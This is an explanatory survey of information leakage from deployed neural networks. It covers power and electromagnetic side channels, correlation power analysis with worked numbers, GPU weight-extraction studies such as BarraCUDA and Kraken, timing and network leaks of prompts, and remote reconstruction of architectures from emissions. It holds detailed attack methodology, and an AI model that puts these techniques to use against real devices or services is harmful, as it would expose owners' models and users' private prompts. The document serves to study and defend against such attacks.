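# Information leakage from deployed neural networks, from hardware to interface, and layered defences against it

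## What does a deployed neural network have to hide, and from whom?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Each time a deployed network runs, whether in a camera, a phone or a data centre, it draws electricity, takes time and moves data through memory. A hosted service also sends packets across the internet. These effects vary with what the network computes, so an observer who measures them can sometimes infer the network's design, its learned numbers or the text a user typed. A side channel is any unintended, observable effect that carries information about a computation, such as its timing, power draw or radio emissions.

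Researchers first studied side channels in chips that encrypt data. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) dates the equivalent work on neural-network chips to the last decade and notes that the target has changed greatly. A cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits and is used in a publicly documented cipher, whereas a network may have billions of secret numbers in a design that the attacker doesn't know either. Attackers therefore rarely recover the whole network, and most attacks target something smaller.

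### What happens when a network runs

A network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W*, adds a second list *b*, and passes the result through a fixed function *g* to output *g*(*Wx* + *b*). A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of *W* and *b* are the weights, which training sets and every later computation uses. The architecture is the number, types, order and sizes of the layers.

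In a large language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward block. Attention uses matrix products to relate each token to those before it. The feed-forward block consists of two matrix multiplications with a function such as ReLU between them.

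A server processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time. To avoid repeating the attention work for earlier tokens, the server keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache. Each decode step must read all the weights and the whole KV cache from memory, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Operators compensate by batching, which uses one reading of the weights for many users' requests. In continuous batching, a waiting request can replace a finished one after any token. Many operators also quantise, storing numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces some rounding.

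How long all this takes depends on the request. Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *GAUSS*, a simulator that Microsoft researchers built for capacity planning, model a prompt that the server handles in chunks of Δ tokens. If the KV cache already holds *c* tokens, chunk number *i* takes

*a* + *b*(*c* + *i*Δ),

where *a* and *b* are now constants measured for the particular machine. With an empty cache and chunks of 1,000 tokens, a 4,000-token prompt costs 4*a* + 10,000*b* and an 8,000-token prompt costs 8*a* + 36,000*b*. A decode step for *B* requests with *C* tokens of context between them takes roughly *p* + *q*(*C*/*B*) + *rB*, with three more constants. Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted to know how many customers a machine can serve. Someone with a stopwatch can run the same arithmetic in reverse and estimate how long a prompt was, as long as queueing and other people's traffic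 do not drown the difference.

### Which secrets, and whose

Four things are worth hiding: the architecture, the weights, the users' inputs and the text that the model generates.

The weights are the expensive part of a neural network. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million. The architecture is often valuable in itself, and an attacker also needs to know it before going after the weights. The attacks on weights that Lee and colleagues survey assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

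Users' inputs can include medical records or financial documents, and even a crude leak about them can do harm. If a diagnostic network sorts scans into "healthy" and "diseased", an attacker who learns only the category has learned the diagnosis. Generated text needs the same protection as the prompt, because an answer usually reveals the question. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks across the whole AI stack, also lists the training data and any private database the system consults as things to protect.

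What needs to be kept secret depends on the service. Many companies run a model whose weights anyone can download. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), an attack on such a service, assumes that the attacker has a complete offline copy of the base model from the start. That leaves the users' text to protect, and perhaps a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the company has trained to adapt the public model to its own purposes. For a closed commercial model, the weights are again the most important secret. A leaked architecture costs the owner money, while a leaked prompt harms a user who had no say in how the operator configured the server.

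### Why a copy need not be exact

An attacker has black-box access to a model when they see only its inputs and outputs, white-box access when they have its full architecture and weights, and grey-box access when they have partial knowledge, typically the architecture alone. Stealing a model is largely a way to move from black-box to white-box access. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for doing so. One is to get the model's abilities without paying for the training. The other is reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy to practise on, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original.

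Neither needs the original weights. Nobody can recover a ReLU network's original weights from its outputs alone, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*x*) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. If the incoming weight is doubled and the outgoing one halved, the neuron computes max(0, 4*x*) and the next layer multiplies that by 1.5. Both versions give 6*x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged.

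The best available target is therefore a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues list two weaker goals. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on the inputs the attacker cares about, including its mistakes. A copy with high task accuracy performs the task as well as the original but may make different mistakes.

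Functional equivalence is hard to reach through queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3*k* that require on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit pixels *p* is 256, so with *k* = 10, a layer of only 30 neurons, an attacker would need about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. These networks are deliberate worst cases, and in the same paper the researchers recover the weights of ordinary two-layer networks when the service returns very precise outputs. Training an imitation also has limits. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker had all the training data and settings.

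The hardness result assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that a side channel breaks this assumption, and they cite an earlier attack that used a chip's power draw to obtain an equivalent network. Rakin, however, judges that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a model with billions of them. He expects attackers to collect coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one has, and to obtain the rest of the copy by training.

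An attacker who only wants to steal a model's abilities may need only its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its model Claude, collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's own account, and Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation. If it is accurate, the largest known campaign of this kind needed no side channel.

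### Five places to stand

What an attacker can measure depends mostly on where the attacker stands.

- Someone near the device can hold a probe or an antenna to it, or tap its power supply. Cameras, drones and other equipment in public places are the obvious targets.
- A co-tenant is another customer, or another program, on the same physical machine. Cloud companies share processors among customers to save money, so the co-tenant can legitimately run code next to the victim's.
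- The machine's operator controls the system software and decides when the victim's program runs and where its memory sits. A cloud company's dishonest administrator fits here, as does an intruder with the same powers.
- A network eavesdropper sees encrypted traffic between user and service and touches neither end.
- An ordinary user has an account, sends prompts, and reads and times the replies.

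Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by privilege, from remote access up to physical possession. The ranking is useful, but how dangerous an attacker is in practice also depends on how many people can get that access. Almost anyone can use a public chatbot, but few people will ever get a probe within a centimetre of a data-centre GPU.

### What counts as a side channel

Secrets can be stolen directly as well as leaked through a side channel. An intruder who uses a stolen password to copy the weight file, for example, does not need to infer the weights.

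Data left in memory after a program has finished with it is a separate problem, because the next program may be able to read it. *LeftoverLocals* (Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, 2024), cited in *CloakLM* (2026), concerns language-model responses exposed this way in a GPU's local memory. Lee and colleagues describe a physical version, the cold-boot attack, in which an attacker chills a memory chip so that it holds its data longer without power, then reads the data.

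In a fault attack, the attacker makes the chip compute something wrong, for example with a clock glitch or a laser pulse. Comparing the wrong answer with the right one can expose a weight. *SNIFF* (2020) uses faults to reverse-engineer networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) counts faults as "active" side-channel attacks, while Lee and colleagues treat them separately. Treating them separately is more practical because the defences have little in common. File permissions prevent theft, wiping memory removes leftover data and error checks catch faults, but none of these changes how much power a multiplication draws.

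Intercepting memory traffic can be either theft or a side-channel attack. A probe on the wires between a chip and its memory picks up unencrypted data directly, which is theft. If the data are encrypted, the probe may still pick up the address and timing of each access, which is a side channel.

### The stack, from circuit to chat window

| Layer | Observable effect | Secret it touches | Usual observer |
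|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Power draw and emissions that vary with the data | Architecture, weights, sometimes inputs | Someone near the device |
| Memory and buses | Addresses, sizes and timing of reads and writes | Architecture; users' text if access depends on it | Operator, or someone near the device |
| Processor caches | Fast or slow access to cache space that the victim also uses | Architecture | Co-tenant |
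| GPU drivers | Delays in moving memory; performance counters | Which model is running; prompt length | Co-tenant |
| Numerical libraries | Rounding differences that change an occasional word | Serving software and type of GPU | Ordinary user |
| Serving software | Response time | Other users' prompts | Ordinary user |
| Network | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Subject or wording of a conversation | Eavesdropper |
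| Public interface | The answers, with probabilities where the service returns them | The model's behaviour, and so a copy of it | Ordinary user |

The last row covers the answers the service sells, which are not a side channel. The table includes them because an attacker will combine them with information from the other rows.

The final column gives the usual observer, but there are exceptions. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe power analysis attacks that don't need an oscilloscope. Some use the power-monitoring software that comes with a processor. In others, a co-tenant on a shared reprogrammable chip builds a measuring circuit beside the victim's.

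The leak in the driver row crosses a boundary that customers pay for. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one processor into isolated partitions. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that on Nvidia's GH200 chip all partitions depend on one driver to move frequently used blocks of memory from the main processor's side to the GPU's. A spy in one partition can time its own memory moves, which slow down when a neighbour keeps the driver busy. The researchers used those delays to tell language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy and to estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because it says the leakage is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the chip's NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not need a shared connection.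 Other companies have responded more urgently to other leaks. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which belongs in the network row, thanks OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft Azure, xAI and Meta for helping to address its findings.

The least intuitive leak comes from rounding, which can reveal the hardware a model runs on. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the sum. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 GPU returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905. Over billions of operations, such differences occasionally change which word a model produces, so a user who knows which prompts are sensitive to them can identify the hardware. This helps both intruders looking for software with known vulnerabilities and customers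 checking that the provider runs the GPU it promised.

### Why saving work leaks information

Some leakage comes from the physics of the chip. A transistor draws current when it switches, and which transistors switch depends on the data, so attackers can recover weights from power draw and emissions even on a chip with no optimizations. Much of the rest comes from efforts to make computation more efficient.

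A shortcut usually begins with a test on the data, such as whether a number is zero, whether a value is already stored, or whether the server has already processed the same text. If the answer is yes, the machine skips work. The time and energy it uses therefore depend on the answer, and anyone who can measure them learns it. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) describes the simplest case, a processor with a fast path for multiplication by zero. *Zebrafix* (2025) describes silent stores, where a processor drops a write because memory already holds the same value. An attacker who controls one of the two values and can detect the dropped write can confirm a guess about the other. Serving software does the same on a larger scale when it reuses the KV cache for a prompt that begins the same way as an earlier one, so the first token arrives sooner.

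Zeros matter especially in neural networks because ReLU produces so many of them. In the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues profiled, the average neuron was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next multiplication, so some serving systems do not fetch its weights. The total time then gives a rough indication of how many neurons were active. The memory addresses reveal far more, because they show which neurons were active, and that pattern depends on the token. Jo and colleagues took the operator's position, recorded the pattern for 100 neurons in the first layer, and tried likely words on their own copy of the model until one matched. They rebuilt prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between texts and gives a perfect match a score of 1. This attack does not work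 against a server that fetches every weight for every token.

Lee and colleagues note that chips designed for neural networks mostly follow a fixed schedule without data-dependent branches, and can compute ReLU in the same number of cycles whatever the input. This removes most of the timing differences that could reveal individual values, but the schedule itself is still visible in memory traffic. Each layer writes its results to memory and the next layer reads them back, so someone observing the traffic can tell where each layer begins and ends, estimate its size, and reconstruct the architecture without seeing the weights.

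## How do power draw and electromagnetic emissions reveal weights?

A chip draws slightly more current when more of its transistors switch, and that current produces a weak electromagnetic field around the wires that carry it. Someone who can measure either effect and knows the network's inputs can work out the weights by testing guesses against the measurements. The standard technique is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers developed to extract keys. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the published attacks and found that all those aimed at weights used CPA or a close variant. The statistical method is the same whether the attacker records power or emissions.

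### Testing a guess

In a network's first layer, the chip multiplies inputs the attacker knows by secret weights. CPA recovers one of those weights as follows.

1. Run the network many times on different known inputs and record a trace each time.
2. Choose a candidate value for the weight and multiply it by each input.
3. Predict how much power the chip would use to handle each product.
4. Calculate how well the predictions match the traces, then repeat for every other candidate and keep the best match.

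Step 3 needs a rule that turns a number into an expected power draw. The simplest is the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the number's binary form. It suits a small microcontroller that resets its data wires to all zeros before each instruction, because every 1 then requires a wire to switch. The alternative is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. For example, replacing 0110 with 0101 gives a Hamming distance of 2. This rule suits registers, the small stores where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on.

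Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker supplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The chip computes 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, which contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones. The attacker's instrument is a little noisy and reads 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.8. To score a guess, the attacker calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predictions *p* and the measurements *t*:

*r* = Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)(*t<sub>i</sub>* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*t<sub>i</sub>* − *t̄*)²]

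Here *p̄* and *t̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and a score of 0 means no linear relationship.

| Guess | Predicted ones for inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | None, because the prediction never varies |

The attacker does not need to know how much power one bit uses. Correlation does not depend on the units of measurement or on any constant background draw, so a badly calibrated probe works as well as a well-calibrated one, provided that the signal rises and falls with the data.

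With only four measurements, a wrong guess could easily have the highest correlation by chance. *Guess My Weight* (2026), a paper on recovering floating-point weights, describes how attackers therefore collect thousands or millions of traces and look for a candidate with a consistently high correlation. They usually don't know in advance when the chip handles the product, so they also repeat the calculation at many moments in the trace. The right guess should produce a peak in correlation at the moment the chip handles the product.

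### Why attackers use running sums

The weights 3 and 6 tie in the table because multiplying by 6 instead of 3 doubles every product, and doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The count of ones stays the same, so an attacker who looks only at products cannot tell 3 from 6, even with more traces.

A layer doesn't stop at the product, however. It adds each product to a running total:

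*s<sub>j</sub>* = *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose earlier multiplications have brought the total to 1. With a weight of 3, the four inputs now give totals of 4, 7, 10 and 16, which contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 ones in binary. With a weight of 6, they give 7, 13, 19 and 31, which contain 3, 3, 3 and 5. The predicted patterns now differ, so the two guesses are no longer tied. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that attackers often get better results by applying the Hamming distance to these totals, because it models the new total replacing the old one.

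An attacker who uses totals must recover the weights in order, because predicting *s<sub>j</sub>* requires *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, which depends on every earlier weight. The first weight also remains difficult to recover, because a total that starts at zero is just the product again. Attackers commonly guess the first two weights together, which for 8-bit weights means testing 65,536 pairs instead of 256 single values.

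### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues first applied this method to neural networks in *CSI Neural Network* (2018; conference version 2019), known in later papers as CSI-NN. They attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. They opened the Atmel's package mechanically and held a small electromagnetic probe over the silicon, while a signal from the board marked the start and end of each computation for the oscilloscope.

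The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have too many possible values to test individually. Batina and colleagues assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and accepted a precision of 0.01, which left about 1,000 candidates. The Atmel chip processed each number one byte at a time, so they could also attack the bytes separately. With 1,000 traces, they could distinguish the correct candidates from the others.

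In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. A network may still work with errors this small in its weights, unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless if a single bit is wrong.

Once the attackers have recovered one layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs to the next layer. Batina and colleagues also used correlation to find where each layer ends. For each neuron, they assumed first that it multiplies the same inputs as the previous neurons, then that it multiplies those neurons' outputs, and kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation. They recovered the layout of a network with three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons this way. The ARM chip needed twice as many measurements, which added about 20 seconds.

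These chips do one multiplication at a time, whereas chips that run larger networks do many at once, and the probe picks up all of them together. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) explains that an attacker must then either guess every weight the chip is processing at that moment or use a local probe that picks up the signal from one processing element.

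Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, took the attack to graphics processors, or GPUs. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, published the paper in 2025. The targets were the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia boards for devices such as cameras and robots. Their attacker starts with a good deal:

- unrestricted physical access to the device;
- knowledge of the network's architecture;
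- an identical board to practise on;
- known inputs, and for 8-bit weights the ability to choose them.

On the practice board, the researchers read the compiled program to learn how Nvidia's software splits each sum. They then removed the heatsink and cooled the chip with an external fan. They used leakage assessment, a statistical test of whether traces depend on the data, to find where and when each weight leaked. They placed the probe between capacitors next to the chip. Several spots on the surface of the Jetson Nano's chip leaked in much the same way, but placing the probe at the capacitors was easier and needed no detailed scan.

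On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. The program updates each running total with one weight at a time, so there were only about 35,000 candidates between −5 and 5 to try for each weight. Because the chip was noisy and its timing unsteady, some weights needed up to 20 million traces, which took 10 days to collect. Aligning the traces took another day or two, after which a graphics card could recover one weight in about six minutes. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a real image-recognition design. They tested it with random weights rather than trained ones, but the method does not depend on how the weights were produced.

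The Orin Nano used 8-bit weights and was quicker to attack, taking one day of measurement and an average of 300,000 traces per weight. But its instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products before writing anything to a register, so the attacker would have to guess four weights at once, or 2<sup>32</sup> combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero leaves one weight to guess, with 256 possible values. The researchers did this in the first convolutional layer with a single-channel image and recovered 316 weights.

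Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker does not set their inputs directly. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues suggest solving equations for a first-layer input that produces zeros in later layers, or collecting many random runs and keeping those in which the right zeros occur. ReLU helps with both because it produces many zeros. The researchers had not shown that either idea works in practice.

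Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which is hard to do for a product sold to the public.

### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked the general-purpose part of the GPU, but large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, recovered weights from the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano.

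The researchers first photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to find the blocks that hold the registers and so decide where to put the probe. They then changed what the attacker predicts.

A GPU runs its threads, which are parallel streams of instructions, in groups of 32 known as warps. Earlier attacks predicted the power draw of a single thread and treated the rest as noise. But the threads in a warp often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time, so a guess about that weight predicts activity in all of them. *Kraken* adds these predictions together. For warp *W<sub>j</sub>* at moment *x*, the expected power is

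*P*(*W<sub>j</sub><sup>x</sup>*) = Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> HD(*s<sub>d</sub><sup>i</sup>*, *s*<sub>*d*+1</sub><sup>*i*</sup>)

where HD is the Hamming distance, *s<sub>d</sub><sup>i</sup>* is the running total for input *i* before the instruction and *s*<sub>*d*+1</sub><sup>*i*</sup> is the total after it. In this experiment *n* was 16.

A simplified case shows why predicting the sum helps. Suppose the probe picks up sixteen equally strong, independent register updates and nothing else. A perfect prediction of one update would correlate with the total at only 1/√16, or 0.25, whereas a perfect prediction of all sixteen would correlate at 1. The number of traces an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so predicting the sum reduces it about sixteenfold. A real chip has much more activity than this, so the actual gain is smaller.

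*Kraken* also combines several moments from the same trace. An image-recognition layer slides each small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture, so every weight comes up again and again with different inputs. If the same weight is in use at moments *x* and *y*, the attacker adds the two predictions:

*P*<sub>comb</sub> = *P*(*W<sub>j</sub><sup>x</sup>*) + *P*(*W<sub>k</sub><sup>y</sup>*)

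The attacker then adds the two measurements and squares the result, *t<sub>c</sub>* = (*t<sub>x</sub>* + *t<sub>y</sub>*)², and correlates *P*<sub>comb</sub> with *t<sub>c</sub>*. The researchers chose the square because it worked best in their experiments. Cryptographers use this kind of combination to defeat masking, a defence that splits secrets into random shares. Here there was no masking, and the researchers combined measurements only to reduce the number of traces they needed.

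Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a two-layer network with 32 kernels of 3 × 3 weights in each layer and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. The number of traces this took is less clear, because the paper gives an average of 300,000 for the warp method and, in the next sentence, gives 100,000 as enough on average. When the researchers combined three moments, the correct value for one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

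*Kraken* overstates its improvement by comparing its figures with the "millions of traces" that *BarraCUDA* required. *BarraCUDA* needed millions for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, which both papers attacked, it needed 300,000 on average and at most 3 million. *Kraken*'s target was harder, since the Tensor Cores do more at once and the chip ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The best evidence for the new method is its result with 10,000 traces, but that result concerns a single weight.

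*Kraken* also depends on chosen inputs. Each total in its test network combined four weights, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that they had to guess only 8 bits. They expect an attack on all four weights at once to need more traces, and they suggest zeroing two inputs at a time as a compromise.

### What quantisation gives away in advance

An attacker can sometimes narrow down the possible weights before measuring anything. To quantise a network, operators usually multiply its weights by a scale and round the results to small integers. They often choose the scale so that the largest absolute weight maps to the largest integer. If the integers run from −127 to 127, the scale is 127 divided by the largest absolute weight. For example, a block with weights 0.12, −0.5, 0.31 and 0.05 has a scale of 127/0.5 = 254 and is stored as 30, −127, 79 and 13.

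At least one of the integers must be 127 or −127, whatever the weights are. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the scheme therefore knows something about the weights from the start. Operators often quantise a network in blocks, each with its own scale, so every block must contain such an integer.

The paper goes too far when it says that this gives the attacker knowledge of each block's weights. The attacker learns that an extreme value is present, but not where it is or what the other values are. For a block of 64 weights, if all integers were equally likely, this would rule out about 60% of the possible combinations, which is only 1.3 bits of information out of roughly 512. It is more useful for checking a recovered block, which must contain a mistake if it has no extreme value.

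### Can the attack reach a large model?

None of these experiments recovered as many as 10,000 weights, while a large language model has billions. Rakin thinks no existing side channel can reliably recover weights on that scale, and the evidence so far fits his view. On Computer Architecture Today, he adds that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a smaller vision model.

Extracting weights is difficult partly because it takes so much work. Batina and colleagues say the effort grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which they consider good for the attacker. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues agree about the proportion but consider it bad for the attacker, because a modern network has so many weights. *BarraCUDA* supports the second view, since its attack takes six minutes per weight. At that rate, one million weights would take more than eleven years on a single machine.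 The work is easy to divide among many machines, and the *BarraCUDA* researchers believe that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model of the kind they attacked, though they could not do so themselves.

Small errors also hinder the attack. They accumulate because recovering each layer relies on the weights recovered from earlier layers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to the weights of trained image classifiers. MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only when the noisy weights had a correlation above 0.9994 with the originals. The researchers put the best correlation achieved by current attacks at 0.9975. DenseNet-121 tolerated more error, keeping 80% accuracy at a correlation of 0.997.

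This objection is weaker for quantised networks. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so a correct guess matches the weight exactly and passes no rounding error on to the next layer. The attacker still has to avoid wrong guesses, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that leakage can differ considerably between layers, so recovering the weights of one layer doesn't guarantee recovering those of later layers.

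### Stealing only the adapter

*Kraken* describes a way to avoid the problem of scale. If a company has adapted a public model with LoRA, the attacker can download almost all the weights and needs to steal only the adapter.

LoRA leaves a public weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 2048 by 2048, it has about 4.2 million weights. With an adapter of rank 8, *B* is 2048 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 2048, so together they have 32,768 weights, less than 1% of the number in *W*. The attacker can also use the public model to calculate the inputs to the first adapter exactly.

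This count assumes that the chip computes the adapter separately. Some operators merge it into *W* before deployment, so the chip handles only the merged matrix. The attacker could subtract the public *W* from the weights they recover, and eight rows and eight columns are normally enough to determine a rank-8 matrix. The attacker would still need to recover 32,704 weights, and rounding in the merged matrix would obscure the small differences between it and *W*.

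How hard is each weight? Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues worked this out for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, running on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Each Tensor Core result there adds eight products of 16-bit weights, so guessing all eight weights at once would mean 128 bits. They propose to vary one input and hold the other seven fixed:

*s* = *w*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub> + (*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>7</sub>*x*<sub>7</sub>)

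The part in brackets is then an unknown constant of at most 32 bits, which the attacker guesses along with *w*<sub>8</sub>. Every weight in the model's first layer has an absolute value between 10<sup>−10</sup> and 1. The researchers count 5,106 possible values in that range, or a little over 12 bits, which brings the total to about 44 bits per weight. The 16-bit format actually has about 8,500 values in the range, counting both signs, but the difference adds less than one bit.

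The adapter on one matrix therefore requires 2<sup>44</sup> × 2<sup>15</sup> = 2<sup>59</sup> guesses, or nearly 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues consider this practical for an attacker with enough computing power. But each guess has to be compared with every trace, which means 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> comparisons for 300,000 traces. If a GPU could make a trillion comparisons per second, 10,000 GPUs would need more than six months for this matrix, one of many in a full model. A government might be able to afford that, but for most attackers it would cost far more than training their own adapter.

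The calculation also assumes that an attacker can change one input number while keeping the other seven the same, which is not normally possible on a language model because a user chooses only words, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. *Kraken* acknowledges that chosen-input attacks do not work on language models for this reason. It suggests that an attacker might force the values with a laser, which the researchers doubt is practical, or attack each multiplication inside the Tensor Cores, whose exact order of operations they had not worked out. Apart from a proof-of-concept measurement with a distant antenna, the paper contains no attack on a language model's weights, and it doesn't recover any part of a LoRA adapter.

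For now, the realistic target is a small network in a device that the attacker can buy. An attacker who buys a smart camera can open it, feed it any picture and leave a probe in place for ten days. A larger GPU has many more processing blocks and may need a probe for each, and removing the heatsink from a consumer card such as the RTX 4090 risks making it overheat and shut down. In a data centre, the attacker would have to open and probe someone else's machine while it serves other customers.

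## What else do emissions reveal, and from how far away?

The attacks on weights described so far need a probe almost touching the chip. An antenna several metres away cannot isolate a single multiplication, but it can pick up the overall pattern of the computation, because each layer of a network uses the graphics card's memory differently. Researchers have reconstructed architectures this way, even through walls. With probes close to the device, they have also recovered information about the images and text that users give a network.

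### How memory traffic turns into a radio signal

A graphics card contains clocks, circuits that oscillate at a steady rate to keep its parts in step, and it radiates weakly at the frequencies of those clocks. Reading or writing memory changes the strength of the signal. AM radio stations use the same principle, amplitude modulation, to carry sound. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, simplify the received signal to

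*s*<sub>EM</sub>(*t*) = *s*<sub>carrier</sub>(*t*) × *s*<sub>DNN</sub>(*t*)

The carrier is the steady oscillation, and *s*<sub>DNN</sub> is the memory activity while the network runs. A receiver tuned to the carrier removes the oscillation, leaving the memory activity.

Liang, Zhan and colleagues had already used this effect in 2022 to identify layers by eye in *CLAIRVOYANCE*. On an Nvidia RTX 2080, they found the signal at 1,700 MHz, one eighth of the memory's transfer rate. The signal from a convolutional layer, which slides its kernels across an image, began with strong oscillations, followed an arc and ended with a gap. A dense layer, in which every input feeds every output, produced an even band. The layers appear as steps in the recording because memory activity jumps or drops between them.

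The length of a step is a clue to the layer's size. For one input size, a layer with 32 kernels of 3 × 3 weights took about 14,200 samples of the recording, one with 64 kernels about 27,500, and one with 128 about 52,800. Different designs can take almost the same time, so Liang and colleagues suggest recording several runs and choosing the most likely design.

Manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to meet interference standards. This spreads the leaked signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to separate from noise. Liang and colleagues measured the pattern of variation on a card of their own and removed its effect from the recording. They could then make out the layers from 2 metres away, behind a 16 cm drywall partition. Short layers such as ReLU remained hard to tell apart, and 28 × 28 pixel images produced too little memory traffic to reveal the layers.

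### Where the far field begins

Close to a source, in the near field, the magnetic field weakens very quickly with distance. Farther out, in the far field, the energy travels as radio waves, and doubling the distance only halves the signal's strength. A common formula for the boundary is

*R* = 2*D*²/*λ*

where *D* is the largest dimension of the source and *λ* is the wavelength. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues apply it to an RTX 4090 whose die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor, is 2.5 cm across. The clock runs at 2,565 MHz, which gives a wavelength of about 12 cm. The boundary is then 2 × 0.025² / 0.12, or about 0.01 m, so the far field starts roughly 1 cm from the die.

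*Kraken* adds that the die may not be the part that radiates. If a 30 cm circuit board acted as the antenna instead, the same formula would put the far-field boundary at 1.5 m, beyond the measuring antenna's distances of 25 cm and 100 cm. The formula is also meant for sources that are large compared with the wavelength, which a 2.5 cm die is not. The usual rule for small sources, *λ*/2π, gives about 2 cm. It is therefore uncertain whether the measuring antenna was in the far field, but the distance itself matters more to an attacker.

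### Reconstructing an architecture from across a room

ModelSpy, an attack that Xiao and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, uses a neural network instead of the human eye to analyse the recordings. The antenna and receiver fit in a 20-litre backpack. The receiver is tuned to 5 GHz, just below the band that WiFi uses. The memory clocks of the tested cards run above 6 GHz, but the signal spreads across enough frequencies to be picked up at 5 GHz.

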